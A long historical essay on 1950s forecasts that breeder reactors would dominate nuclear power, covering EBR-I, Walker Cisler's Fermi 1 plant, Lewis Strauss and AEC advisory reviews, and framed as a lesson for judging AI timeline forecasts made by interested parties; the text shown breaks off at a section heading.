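# The 1950s forecasts that breeder reactors would dominate nuclear power, and what they imply for AI timelines set by interested parties

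## Breeder reactors and why they seemed necessary, 1944 to 1953

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. In the 1950s Walker Cisler, president of the electricity company Detroit Edison, expected breeders to dominate commercial nuclear power and make its fuel supply almost limitless. Lewis Strauss backed the breeder that Cisler set out to build. Strauss was chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Ordinary water-cooled reactors became the commercial standard instead, and they remain the standard seventy years later.

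The episode matters outside the history of energy because many of the people who now forecast the arrival of very powerful AI are in a position like Cisler's. A promoter forecast is a forecast by someone who gains money, funding, office or standing if others believe it. Several of the best-known dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, come from people who run, finance or work for the companies trying to build it. Those people may also know more about the subject than anyone else, as the breeder's advocates did in 1953, so a stake in the outcome isn't enough reason to dismiss a forecast. How much the failure of one confident promoter forecast should lower confidence in others depends a good deal on what the breeder's advocates knew, what they merely assumed, and which of the two caused their forecast to fail.

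### Counting neutrons

A reactor gets its heat from fission. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, two or three new neutrons fly out, which can split further nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. Fission of one kilogram of fuel releases about 21 million kilowatt-hours of heat, compared with 7.4 kilowatt-hours from burning a kilogram of coal, according to *Piles of the Future Review* (1944), which reactor scientists in Chicago prepared for a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman.

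Few kinds of nucleus are fissile, meaning that they can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium (Touran, 2020, *Nuclear Reactor Development History*). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is fertile, meaning that it can become fissile after absorbing a neutron. The neutron turns it into uranium-239, which has a half-life of 23.5 minutes and decays into neptunium-239. That has a half-life of 2.4 days and decays into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Any reactor containing uranium-238 makes some plutonium this way. A breeder makes more fissile atoms than it destroys, so in principle it can use all of the uranium instead of 0.7% of it, a gain of about 140 times. In *History and Status of the EBR*, a report for the AEC, Unbehaun (1953) put the gain in fissile material lower, at 30 to 40 times.

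Whether a given reactor breeds comes down to bookkeeping. Suppose that for each neutron the fuel absorbs, it releases on average η new ones (η is the Greek letter eta). One of these must go back into the fuel to keep the chain going. At least one more must enter a fertile atom, to replace the fissile atom just destroyed. Steel and coolant swallow some of what remains, and some leaks out of the reactor. If L stands for those losses, then

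breeding ratio = η − 1 − L

where the breeding ratio is the number of fissile atoms produced divided by the number destroyed. Above 1, the reactor breeds. So η has to be larger than 2 + L, and everything depends on how far above 2 it lies.

For plutonium, the answer depends on how fast the neutrons are moving. Finan's *Fast Neutron Breeder* (1957) gives a figure of 2.88 neutrons released per plutonium fission. But some plutonium nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting. With slow neutrons, 42 nuclei do this for every 100 that split, so η is 2.88 divided by 1.42, or 2.03. That leaves 0.03 of a neutron to cover every loss in the reactor, which is far too little. With fast neutrons, only 9 nuclei do this for every 100 that split, so η rises to 2.64, which leaves 0.64 of a neutron. Fast neutrons also split some uranium-238 directly, which releases a few more neutrons.

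Four years before Finan, Unbehaun had worked with more generous numbers for fast neutrons, and had cautioned that some of them were probably too high. The table sets the two side by side. (Uranium-233 is the fissile material that thorium, another fertile element, turns into.)

| Neutrons released per neutron absorbed (η) | Slow, Unbehaun | Slow, Finan | Fast, Unbehaun | Fast, Finan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
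| Uranium-235 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.5 | 2.20 |
| Uranium-233 | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.49 |
| Plutonium-239 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.95 | 2.64 |

On these figures, the highest possible breeding ratio for plutonium, assuming no losses and no contribution from uranium-238, fell from 1.95 to 1.64 in four years. Part of the fall may come from the choice of neutron speed, since "fast" covers a range. Real reactors have lower ratios than this ideal. Finan calculated that in Cisler's reactor, which was to start on uranium-235, 494 of every 1,000 neutrons produced would make plutonium and 415 would be absorbed by uranium-235. The breeding ratio would therefore be 494/415, or 1.19.

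Fast neutrons are much less likely than slow ones to split a nucleus. Sorensen (2013) calculates in *Thorium Research in the Manhattan Project Era* that nearly 700 plutonium atoms present the same target to a fast neutron as one atom does to a slow neutron. A fast breeder therefore needs a large stock of expensive fissile material, packed tightly, so its heat comes from a very small space. Finan's core was a cylinder about 30 inches across and 30 inches high that was meant to produce 268 megawatts of heat. Water could not be the coolant because it slows neutrons, which would defeat the purpose of the design. Liquid sodium hardly slows or absorbs neutrons, conducts heat very well, and stays liquid at low pressure at temperatures high enough to drive a steam turbine. But sodium burns on contact with air or water, and in a power station only the walls of the steam generator's tubes separate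 it from water.

A breeder needs a chemical plant as well as a reactor. The new plutonium forms inside the fuel rods and in a surrounding blanket of uranium, mixed with radioactive waste. The plant has to dissolve the metal, separate the plutonium and make it into new fuel. Radiation damages the rods long before the reactor has used up the fuel in them. Unbehaun thought that a fast breeder would have to burn at least 10% of its enriched fuel per pass to be economical. At that rate, most of the fuel is reprocessed many times, and small losses add up. With a breeding ratio of 1.2, a reactor that burns 10% of its load gains 2% of the load on each pass, so losing 1% in reprocessing would halve the gain.

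### Doubling time

The surplus matters because it is what starts the next breeder. The doubling time is the number of years a breeder needs to produce enough surplus fuel to start a second one like it:

doubling time = fissile inventory ÷ (fissile material consumed per year × (breeding ratio − 1))

A large power station might have a total of four tonnes of fissile material in its reactor and reprocessing plant. If it consumes one tonne a year at a breeding ratio of 1.2, it makes 1.2 tonnes, puts one tonne back, and has 0.2 tonnes left over each year. After 20 years the surplus reaches four tonnes, enough to start a second reactor.

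American electricity demand at the time doubled about every ten years. Even if breeders had supplied all of the country's electricity at first, growing only on their own surplus would have left them supplying half of it twenty years later, because their number would have doubled while demand quadrupled. After forty years they would have supplied a quarter. A fleet could do somewhat better by pooling its surplus and starting a new reactor whenever four tonnes had accumulated, since the new reactors would then breed too. It would grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years, which is still too slow. Keeping pace with demand would take a breeding ratio near 1.3, or an inventory of less than three tonnes per reactor.

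So on these assumptions, breeders alone could not have kept up with demand. They would have needed starting fuel from ordinary reactors, whose plutonium Unbehaun suggested as a cheap fuel for breeders. Producing that fuel would have required mining a lot of uranium before breeders could make mining less important.

In December 1958 Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that demand for nuclear power would double every 5 to 10 years, and concluded that breeders had to double at least as fast. In *U233 Breeders*, also from Oak Ridge, Ergen (1958) judged that plutonium breeders doubled too slowly to supply a large fraction of a growing economy's energy from uranium at about its existing cost. Oak Ridge favoured a rival breeder that ran on thorium, so it had an interest in criticising plutonium breeders, but the arithmetic is sound and other nuclear engineers could have done it too.

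### The shortage of uranium

The idea of using uranium-238 as fuel is older than the first reactor. In *Fast Neutron Fission of U238 and the Production of Element 94239*, Szilard (1943) credited it to the physicist Louis Turner, who had suggested in the spring of 1940 that a chain reaction could use uranium-238 by first turning it into plutonium.

The breeder reactor became a plan in Chicago in April 1944, at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the part of the wartime bomb project that designed reactors. The design group had finished its main job, the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the laboratory's leaders had begun to think about what it would do after the war. The scarcity of fissile material was a common concern. According to Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, nobody knew whether there was enough uranium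 for a significant number of weapons, let alone for power stations.

On 26 April 1944 Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first reactor, described to colleagues a large "mother plant" that would make plutonium for a series of smaller ones. *Notes on Meeting of April 26, 1944* (1944) records his estimates. For a sphere of mixed uranium and plutonium 70 centimetres in radius, he calculated breeding ratios of 1.10 to 1.30, depending on constants that no one had yet measured properly, and he expected a surrounding layer of uranium to improve these ratios. The sphere would need about two tons of plutonium. The first shipment of plutonium that the laboratory's chemists received from a reactor, at the start of that year, weighed 1,500 micrograms. Fermi did not think the quantity needed ruled out the design. His serious objection was that he saw no easy way to remove heat from such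 a compact core. Leo Szilard then proposed a molten bismuth-lead alloy as the coolant and added that someone should look into liquid sodium.

Fermi explained the principle again that evening in a lecture to the whole staff. Afterwards Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Alvin Weinberg, three of the physicists from the morning meeting, were walking between two university buildings when one of them said the thing needed a name. Weinberg, quoted by Sorensen, recalled that Szilard came up with "breeder".

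Two days later the physicist Philip Morrison reported on the uranium supply, according to notes that Sorensen reproduces. Morrison counted about 20,000 tons in sight worldwide, half of it in the United States and Canada. If reactors used only the uranium-235 in that half, they would meet the country's total power consumption for nine months. Szilard concluded that reactors should use the uranium-238 as well.

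Szilard then estimated how long a breeder would take to double its fuel. He assumed a core with two tons of enriched material, a tenth of it plutonium, running at 125,000 kilowatts, and got four and a half years, the first doubling time anyone in the group offered. Wigner doubted it on the spot and thought 10 to 20 years more likely, by which time, he said, picking up a remark of Morrison's, "we may be burning water." Szilard's figure assumed a net gain of one fissile atom for every atom destroyed, which is a breeding ratio of 2. With the ratio of 1.2 that Finan later calculated for an actual design, the same calculation gives about 22 years, roughly five times Szilard's estimate and slightly above Wigner's range.

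Morrison's survey also contained evidence against the shortage. Rich ore that had already been found was scarce, but ordinary rock in the Earth's crust contains about 4 parts per million of uranium. By comparing costs with gold mining, Morrison estimated that rock with 5 to 10 parts per million would be worth mining for power, even using only the uranium-235. His estimate was rough and probably too hopeful, but it placed the threshold just above the crustal average. On 5 May he passed on early results from the US Geological Survey that the metallurgist Zay Jeffries had heard by word of mouth. According to *Notes on Meeting of May 5, 1944* (Ohlinger, 1944), the surveyors had found many bodies of granite with up to 100 parts per million and a few with up to 1,000. By October the scientists were repeating the scarcity figures to Tolman's committee in *Piles of the Future Review*, together with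 a warning from Jeffries that such estimates "have little meaning". Nobody had ever paid what uranium was now worth, and he was almost certain that higher prices would lead to the discovery of large new deposits, as they later did.

The people who made the scarcity argument in 1944 were meeting in secret and had no reactor to sell, so it wasn't a sales pitch, although their laboratory did want peacetime work. Their figures were honest but held only at a given price. Jeffries said so, but people can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the figures.

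Walter Zinn, a close colleague of Fermi's, began working on breeder design in the summer of 1944, and in 1946 he became head of the Chicago laboratory, by then renamed Argonne National Laboratory. Writing for the AEC's scientific advisers in 1947, he again argued from the ore shortage. Known ore seemed hardly enough for a modest number of weapons, and he believed breeding was the only hope for power reactors. Cochran and colleagues record that he persuaded the AEC to give the breeder a high priority and insisted on directing the work himself. Fermi gave lectures in support of the breeder, and in 1945 he had predicted that the first country to develop one would have a great competitive advantage in atomic energy. According to Touran, two of the four new reactors that the AEC funded in 1947 were meant to explore breeding.

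### EBR-I

One of the two was Zinn's Experimental Breeder Reactor, later known as EBR-I. The AEC approved it in November 1947 for a site near Chicago. Zinn then asked to move it to the Idaho desert, where he could run it at higher power and with more plutonium. Construction cost about $2.7 million, and Argonne spent roughly another $2.5 million on research and engineering. The first load of fuel was too small to sustain a chain reaction, so the operators added more, and the reactor started on 24 August 1951 with 51.8 kilograms of uranium-235. Its core was about the size of a football. The designers cooled it with a mixture of sodium and potassium because pure sodium is solid at room temperature and would have needed auxiliary heating.

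On 20 December 1951, EBR-I lit four 200-watt bulbs. The next day the staff cut off the outside supply and ran the whole building on 150 kilowatts from the reactor. EBR-I was built to find out whether breeding worked, and Unbehaun called the electricity incidental and asked readers not to compare its cost with that of ordinary power.

The answer took more than another year. Early in 1953, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst*, technicians sent samples from the uranium blanket around the core to Argonne's chemists in Chicago, who found plutonium in them. On 4 June Gordon Dean, chairman of the AEC, told a meeting of electricity companies in Atlantic City that the reactor was making plutonium at a rate "at least equal" to the rate at which it burned uranium-235. In an analogy reported by Time magazine, he compared this to a world with only 100 gallons of gasoline, where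 burning the gasoline in the presence of water turned some of the water into new gasoline.

"At least equal" was careful wording. Measurements that the AEC published in 1956 gave a breeding ratio of 1.00 ± 0.04 by chemical analysis and 1.01 ± 0.05 by physical methods. Zinn's group had roughly estimated a gain of 0.2 when it sketched the design at the end of 1945. At a ratio of 1.01, the four-tonne power station in the example above would take 400 years to double its fuel. EBR-I was tiny and ran on uranium-235, the poorest of the three fuels for fast breeding, so its low ratio did not make it a failure. It showed that a reactor could replace the fissile material it burned, and that a fast reactor with a liquid-metal coolant could raise steam and make electricity.

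A power company needed to know more than EBR-I could show. Unbehaun wrote in April 1953, seven weeks before Dean's speech, that there was not enough data to tell whether the fuel would survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons. He also advised against using EBR-I's neutron measurements to design a big reactor, because its core was too small and its geometry too peculiar. Nor could EBR-I show that a sodium-cooled plant would run reliably month after month, and in November 1955 about half of its core melted during a test. The widest gap was in scale, since the plant that Cisler's group designed was to produce 100 megawatts of electricity, several hundred times as much as EBR-I.

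The published evidence on cost was discouraging in 1953. *Industrial Atomic Power*, a news report in the July issue of Physics Today, covered Dean's announcement and the findings of four industrial groups that had studied power reactors for the AEC. All four, including Detroit Edison's, agreed that no one could build a reactor in the very near future that would pay for itself on electricity alone. To break even, it would also have to sell its plutonium to the government, whose only use for plutonium was in bombs. Zinn nevertheless took a long-range plan to the AEC that started with a larger breeder in Idaho. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he was convinced that breeders were the only reactors that could compete with coal and oil in the long run. EBR-I had produced almost no information about costs to support that forecast.

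## What the promoters forecast in the 1950s, and what they stood to gain

Some in Detroit shared Zinn's belief in the breeder. In the autumn of 1950, Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical proposed a joint study of power reactors to the AEC. By June 1952, according to an *Industrial Atomic Power* item in Physics Today, they had offered to put $250,000 into further studies and some development work. On 30 May 1953 the AEC released their findings along with those of three other industrial teams. According to the July 1953 *Industrial Atomic Power* report, the Detroit team's central claim was that nuclear power would apparently cover its costs only if breeders were developed. The two companies thought the value of a breeder's net gain in fuel might offset the high cost of building a reactor.

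The companies ruled out a commercial future for nuclear power without breeders, but they didn't promise that breeders would succeed, and the passage gives no year or market share. Someone could have agreed with them and still expected nuclear power never to be profitable. They were proved wrong when ordinary reactors found a commercial market without breeders.

The other three teams had the same access to the AEC's secret data but favoured different designs. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), an official history of nuclear regulation, describes their work. Monsanto worked on a graphite reactor cooled by sodium. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago looked first at one design cooled by helium and another cooled by heavy water. Pacific Gas and Electric and the engineering firm Bechtel studied both a heavy-water reactor and a breeder. So only one team considered the breeder necessary,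 and that team had chosen to study breeders. A few days before the AEC released the reports, the aircraft maker North American Aviation presented yet another design to the press in New York. Its chairman, J. H. Kindelberger, explained the purpose by saying, "Frankly, we are in the market for customers."

The AEC made its own forecast that May, telling Congress in a policy statement that competitive nuclear power seemed "achievable in the foreseeable future" if the nation kept up a strong development effort. That condition amounted to continued funding for the AEC. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also required the AEC to report to the president once any civilian use of atomic energy had developed far enough to be of practical value, and the AEC wrote in the same statement that the time for such a report had not come.

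### Did Cisler give a date?

Cisler became president of Detroit Edison in December 1951. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he was a key industry witness when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the senators and representatives who oversaw the AEC, held hearings on private nuclear power in 1953 and on a new atomic energy law in 1954. The 1953 hearings ran from 24 June to 31 July and are printed in the committee's *Atomic power development and private enterprise* (1953). In 1954 Cisler stressed how aggressively his company and its partners had prepared to build a full-sized plant. He preferred the breeder, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, because of its promise to make the scarcity of uranium-235 irrelevant.

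Neither history gives a year by which Cisler expected breeders to dominate. The usual summary of his belief comes from an encyclopedia, and he may never have put it that way. He is known to have backed a date only for a single reactor. When his group applied for a construction permit in January 1956, it expected the plant to be running in 1959 or 1960.

He is hard to score because he left no forecast that can be marked right or wrong in a given year, such as a stated share of capacity by 1975. The record supports only the weaker claim that he thought the breeder was the economic route to nuclear power, and was confident enough to commit his company to a large one on a schedule of about four years. That commitment is decent evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he had good grounds, because three other teams had drawn different conclusions from the same AEC data.

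### Strauss and "too cheap to meter"

Strauss became AEC chairman in 1953 after a career in investment banking, and he supported private industry. In his closing statement at the 1953 hearings, he argued that nuclear power needed both government expertise and private competition. In August 1955 the AEC under his chairmanship accepted Detroit Edison's proposal for a 100-megawatt breeder, judging that it showed enough "promise of significantly advancing power reactor technology" to justify negotiating a contract. In June 1956, when Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build power reactors itself, he told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States was "not engaged in a kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*.

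None of this is a forecast about breeders. Strauss backed one breeder project under a policy of letting companies build reactors, and the same policy supported a boiling-water reactor near Chicago, so his backing doesn't show that he expected breeders to dominate nuclear power.

He became famous for telling a meeting of science writers in September 1954 that it was not too much to expect that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". In the same sentence he looked forward to the end of famine, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives.

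Strauss almost certainly meant fission, the process used in the reactors that the AEC was then promoting, although nuclear advocates have long maintained that he meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's own association, made the fullest case for fusion in 1980. It argued that Strauss had fusion in mind but could not name it, because the fusion programme he championed was still secret in 1954. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this argument. His staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission reactors, isotopes and the new atomic energy law. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about the remark and about commercial power from "atomic piles", the old name for fission reactors. He replied that the day might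 be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he spoke publicly about fusion in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very".

But he told the science writers that a serious government body ought not to make predictions, and that he would make a few "as a person". Given his job, a listener could understandably have missed the distinction. William Laurence of the New York Times, who was in the audience, featured the phrase in articles and a book, and wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

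The electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain prices to customers. Here the people with the most money at stake were sceptical, because customers would hold them to the promise.

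The Cleveland objection also applies to breeders, although it wasn't about them. If fuel makes up, say, a fifth of the cost of electricity, even free fuel lowers the cost by a fifth at most. Nearly all of a breeder's benefit comes from its fuel, so if it costs more to build than an ordinary reactor, the extra cost can easily cancel the saving unless the government pays a high price for the surplus plutonium.

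### Forecasts with dates

Other forecasters named years and quantities for nuclear power in general. They all made these forecasts amid worries about fossil fuel. In 1952 a presidential commission under William Paley had suggested that world shortages might become serious as early as 1975.

The AEC predicted that the United States would have 2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960. Six years later, according to *Time*, it admitted that the country would be lucky to have 0.75 gigawatts. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, judge that none of the AEC's main reactor programmes at the end of 1953 promised significant civilian power within the decade. The forecast therefore depended heavily on plants that the AEC hoped private companies would build.

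The most thorough forecast came in January 1956 from a panel of nine citizens appointed by the Joint Committee. Time's *Atomic Energy* describes its chairman, Robert McKinney, as a newspaper publisher, company director and cattle breeder from New Mexico who was not a scientist and owed the post to his friendship with the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson. Over ten months, his staff commissioned 50 studies and interviewed 327 experts. The panel dismissed atomic cars, airliners and locomotives as impractical. It was hopeful about electricity, but attached many conditions to its forecasts.

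| Forecast for the United States | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960 | AEC | About 0.4 gigawatts |
| Less than 0.8 gigawatts by 1960 | McKinney panel | About 0.4 gigawatts |
| Nuclear power could match conventional plants on cost by 1965 | McKinney panel | Utilities had begun to order light-water plants on that expectation, but none of those plants was running yet |
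| Perhaps 135 gigawatts by 1980, a fifth of all capacity | McKinney panel | About 52 gigawatts, or 9% |

The panel forecast well over four years, when it could count the seven plants that companies were building or planning, but badly over 24 years. Demand for electricity explains little of the later error. If the 135 gigawatts of nuclear capacity it forecast for 1980 was to be a fifth of the total, the panel expected a total of about 675 gigawatts, and the actual figure was about 580. Its forecast was therefore about 16% too high for total capacity and about 160% too high for nuclear capacity.

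Going from 0.8 to 135 gigawatts in 20 years means doubling every 2.7 years. On the assumptions used earlier, breeders fueled only by their own surplus would have needed at least 14 years to double, so most of this growth would have had to run on newly mined uranium. But the panel, as Time reported, warned that the country might have more uranium than civilian reactors could use if military demand fell while nuclear power was still small. It advised the AEC to cut back on buying ore and let a free market set the price of uranium. In 1956, then, an official panel that was very optimistic about nuclear power doubted the near-term uranium scarcity that was the main reason for hurrying to build breeders.

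A third forecast came from the Atomic Industrial Forum, an association that businessmen, engineers, scientists and educators had founded in 1953. In 1955 it published a survey of the industry's prospects up to 1965, which Time called the most comprehensive forecast yet of private atomic energy. The AEC collaborated closely on the survey, and Cisler headed both the Forum and Detroit Edison. The three organizations also shared data and staff time, so agreement among their forecasts would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts.

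### The General Advisory Committee

The physicist Isidor Rabi chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers. In the summer and autumn of 1954, its reactor subcommittee, under Walter Whitman, visited the main reactor projects and wrote a report on them. The AEC's *Minutes, Forty-second Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1954) record that the full committee unanimously adopted the report on 4 November and that Rabi sent it to Strauss on 23 November.

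The members accepted that EBR-I had shown breeding was possible, but they doubted that a power station could do it. A useful fast breeder would have to produce about 1,000 kilowatts of heat per litre of core. Removing that much heat takes a lot of coolant and metal, which slow some of the neutrons and reduce breeding, and nobody yet knew by how much. The committee concluded that the fast breeder offered "little hope for early success in making competitive power". It saw the fast breeder as a long-range prospect, for when other reactors ran short of fissile material and needed an efficient use for their plutonium. It classed the design as a promising "long-shot", together with Oak Ridge's homogeneous reactor, whose fuel was dissolved in liquid.

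They also thought the schedule for Zinn's second breeder, EBR-II, might be too optimistic. Argonne planned to have it ready to operate in January 1958. Mazuzan and Walker report that by 1956 the expected date was 1959.

The committee approved of Argonne's breeder work and praised Zinn, who preferred to keep the laboratory on small reactors because a large commercial plant would make his staff cautious and leave them less room to experiment. Cisler's group was preparing to build a large plant based on Zinn's results. The committee did not dispute that breeders would eventually be useful, but it disagreed with Cisler's group about when that would happen and how much anyone knew.

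Its other judgements were mixed. The members thought that Argonne's boiling-water reactor looked "quite promising" as an early source of nuclear power, and reactors of that type did succeed. But if the government insisted on another large demonstration plant, they recommended building a sodium-cooled graphite reactor instead of a breeder, and the graphite type never caught on.

The subcommittee's method may have helped. It invited senior staff from rival projects to sit in on one another's presentations, and found the discussion useful because "salesmanship and promotion are minor considerations" among such people. The case for the breeder in Detroit rested on estimates of future power costs. The subcommittee paid little attention to such estimates because they depended on assumptions about which technical obstacles engineers could overcome.

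The doubters had less at stake in the breeder than Cisler did, since no committee member's company or career depended on whether it worked. But they advised the AEC, which paid for much of American nuclear science, and several came from institutions that wanted its money. At the same meeting, they discussed which universities should get large particle accelerators. Eugene Wigner, who had doubted Szilard's doubling time in 1944 and now sat on the reactor subcommittee, excused himself because Princeton, his university, had applied. Another member admitted that he could not be completely objective but still gave his opinion. On reactors, however, the committee could recommend one design over another without losing anything.

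### What the promoters stood to gain

Cisler had the most concentrated interest. He was president of Detroit Edison, of the Forum, of the group of 42 companies that designed the breeder, and of the company that was to build and own it. Success would have made Detroit Edison a leader in a new industry. Failure would have lost it money and damaged its reputation, so Cisler had a motive to forecast accurately as well as to persuade. The AEC's safety advisers doubted in 1956 that his reactor would be safe at its chosen site, but even they praised the group's willingness "to risk its capital and prestige".

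Some of the capital was public, though. On 16 June 1953 Sterling Cole, then the Joint Committee's chairman, told the House that nobody yet knew whether private enterprise would put up the money, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lawrence Hafstad, the AEC's head of reactor development, told the General Advisory Committee in November 1954 that expected returns were too low to attract private investors and that the government had to "feed in money somehow". Two months later the AEC invited companies to propose demonstration plants. According to Holl and colleagues, it would lend them the fuel, charge only for what they burned, open its laboratories to them and help with development costs. Two of the four applicants proposed government projects in which industry would take part. The people hearing the hopeful forecasts therefore included those deciding how much to subsidise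 the new industry.

There was also a political fight over who should own the plants. Americans had argued about public and private electricity since the 1930s, and the argument resumed over reactors because taxpayers had paid for the technology. In 1953 Representative Chet Holifield accused "self-serving" industrialists of trying to turn the atomic programme to their own profit. Gordon Dean, still the AEC's chairman, answered that the government would be giving nothing away, since companies would own only what they had paid for. For Strauss and the Eisenhower administration, visible progress by private companies was an argument against government construction. In 1956 Strauss told the Joint Committee that the programme was accomplishing far more than anyone had reason to expect in 1954.

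His opponents were almost as hopeful about the technology. Holifield and Senator Albert Gore wanted the government to build several types of reactor because they thought nuclear power was important and private companies were too slow. The House sent their bill back to committee by 203 votes to 191, with help from coal-state Democrats who opposed nuclear power altogether. Those Democrats also had an obvious stake, which gave them a reason to be pessimistic, so discounting every forecast by an interested party would have left few forecasts.

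The law required the AEC to promote civilian nuclear power. The agency chose the projects, supplied the research for them and then helped the industry forecast its own growth. An official who expected little from civilian reactors would have had trouble explaining why Congress should keep funding them.

The Cold War was behind all of this. In its 1953 statement, the AEC warned that losing the lead in nuclear power would be a major setback to the country's position in the world. Eisenhower offered peaceful atomic technology to other nations in a speech at the United Nations that December, and one official hoped for an "Atomic Marshall Plan", named after the American aid programme that had helped rebuild Western Europe. Gore called the contest with Britain and the Soviet Union a race in which anything short of victory would be a disaster. McKinney's panel wanted a definite timetable for delivering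 nuclear plants abroad, partly as proof of America's peaceful intentions. National prestige was a reason to build reactors even if they lost money, so it gave politicians little cause to examine the economics closely.

Strauss received the General Advisory Committee's assessment of the fast breeder nine months before the AEC accepted Cisler's proposal. The acceptance could be reconciled with the assessment, because the committee wanted breeder research to continue and Cisler's companies were offering to pay for much of a very large experiment. But the AEC's technical reviewers noted in 1955 that a great deal of research remained, and that Cisler's success would depend largely on the government's breeder programme, whose second reactor, EBR-II, was still only a plan.

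## Fermi 1 from permit to closure, 1955 to 1972

Cisler's breeder was the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant, or Fermi 1. It could show whether a group of power companies could build a large breeder roughly on time and on budget and then run it well enough to sell electricity, though one plant could not show whether breeders would dominate nuclear power.

### The companies and the design

Atomic Power Development Associates, Cisler's group of 42 companies, designed the reactor with the physicist Hans Bethe as a consultant. Cisler's Power Reactor Development Company would build and own it and sell its steam to Detroit Edison, which would own the turbine. In March 1957 the company estimated that the reactor would cost $43.2 million. According to Mazuzan and Walker, it had pledges of $23.5 million from 21 member companies, $15 million in promised bank loans, and $7 million in research and equipment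 from the design group. But members could leave at any time. When a lawyer asked what ensured that the design group's contributions would continue, the chairman of the finance committee answered that the members were interested in the project, and that "we rely absolutely on that".

The AEC agreed to provide up to $4.45 million in research, consulting and training, about a tenth of the estimated cost, and to waive its charge for using the fuel for up to five years. The promoters still considered the plant private. *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960* (Touran, 2024) describes the plant as financed entirely with private funds and lists the AEC's help separately.

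The core held pins of uranium-molybdenum alloy, each a sixth of an inch across. Sodium becomes radioactive as it passes through a reactor, so the designers put a second sodium circuit between the reactor's circuit and the steam generators. If a steam generator tube leaked, water would come into contact only with nonradioactive sodium.

EBR-I had produced 1.2 megawatts of heat, according to Cochran and colleagues. Fermi 1 was to start at 300 megawatts, 250 times as much. EBR-II, Argonne's second breeder, was to produce 62.5 megawatts. Running it first would have split the increase into two steps, the first about 50-fold and the second about 5-fold. But EBR-II was not due until 1959, too late for Cisler's schedule.

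### The EBR-I meltdown

A reactor is easier to control if its chain reaction weakens as the reactor heats up, which engineers call a negative temperature coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, heat strengthens the reaction, which makes more heat. EBR-I had shown a positive coefficient under some conditions, and Argonne's scientists wanted to know why.

On 29 November 1955 they ran a test in which they raised the power while sharply reducing the coolant flow, knowing that the core might melt. When the chief scientist ordered a shutdown, the operator misunderstood and used the slow, motor-driven control rods. The scientist then triggered the fast shutdown himself. The episode lasted about two seconds, and 40 to 50% of the core melted.

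The likely cause was that the fuel rods bowed inward. Each rod was hotter on the side facing the centre of the core, so that side expanded more. The bowing packed the fuel more tightly, so fewer neutrons escaped and the reaction grew stronger. Argonne built a new core with the rods held firmly apart, and the instability disappeared.

The AEC described this result more cautiously in the body of its *Status Report on Fast Reactors as of 1959* (1960) than in the summary. In the body, it wrote that there was "circumstantial evidence" for bowing but that the cause was not yet conclusively proven. In the summary, it wrote that the new core had "established" that fast reactors were not inherently less safe than other types. The bowing explanation was probably correct, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought the evidence stronger than it was.

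### The safety committee's letter

The company's January 1956 application for a construction permit went to the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. In March a physicist on Cisler's team described three hypothetical accidents to some of the committee's members. In the first, the sodium boiled away and the surrounding blanket crushed the core, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. In another, melted fuel collected at the bottom of the reactor and started a new chain reaction. He had not yet calculated how much energy that accident or the third would release.

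The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its conclusions to the AEC on 6 June. The members called the reactor "a greater step beyond the existing state of the art" than any other that industry had proposed at a similar power. They knew of no facts or calculations showing that it would be unsafe at its site on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. But they had too little information to give assurance that the company could run it there without danger to the public. They doubted that experiments could supply that information in time unless the AEC expanded its own research, and found it "impossible to say" whether the experiments would do so even then. They wanted proof that EBR-I's instability could not occur in the new design, that the containment building would hold after a meltdown, and that falling pieces of the core could not suddenly form a new critical mass.

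Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, explained the letter to AEC officials on 21 June and told them he belonged to an optimistic minority. Mazuzan and Walker report that he was "about 95%" confident that the recommended experiments would give enough assurance, and that he put some other members' confidence "as low as 50%".

Brooks then wrote a separate letter about problems that no one had yet thought of. He expected "serious surprises" in a technology as new as the sodium-cooled fast reactor, and many of them could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affected whether the reactor was safe or even usable. Experiments and theory could answer the known questions one at a time, but engineers needed a prototype to find the unknown ones. He based this expectation on experience with other new technologies, where he said such surprises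 always occurred, rather than on a particular flaw he had found in the design. He thought it was probably wrong to single out Cisler's reactor, because the same was true of every industrial project.

### How the AEC granted the permit

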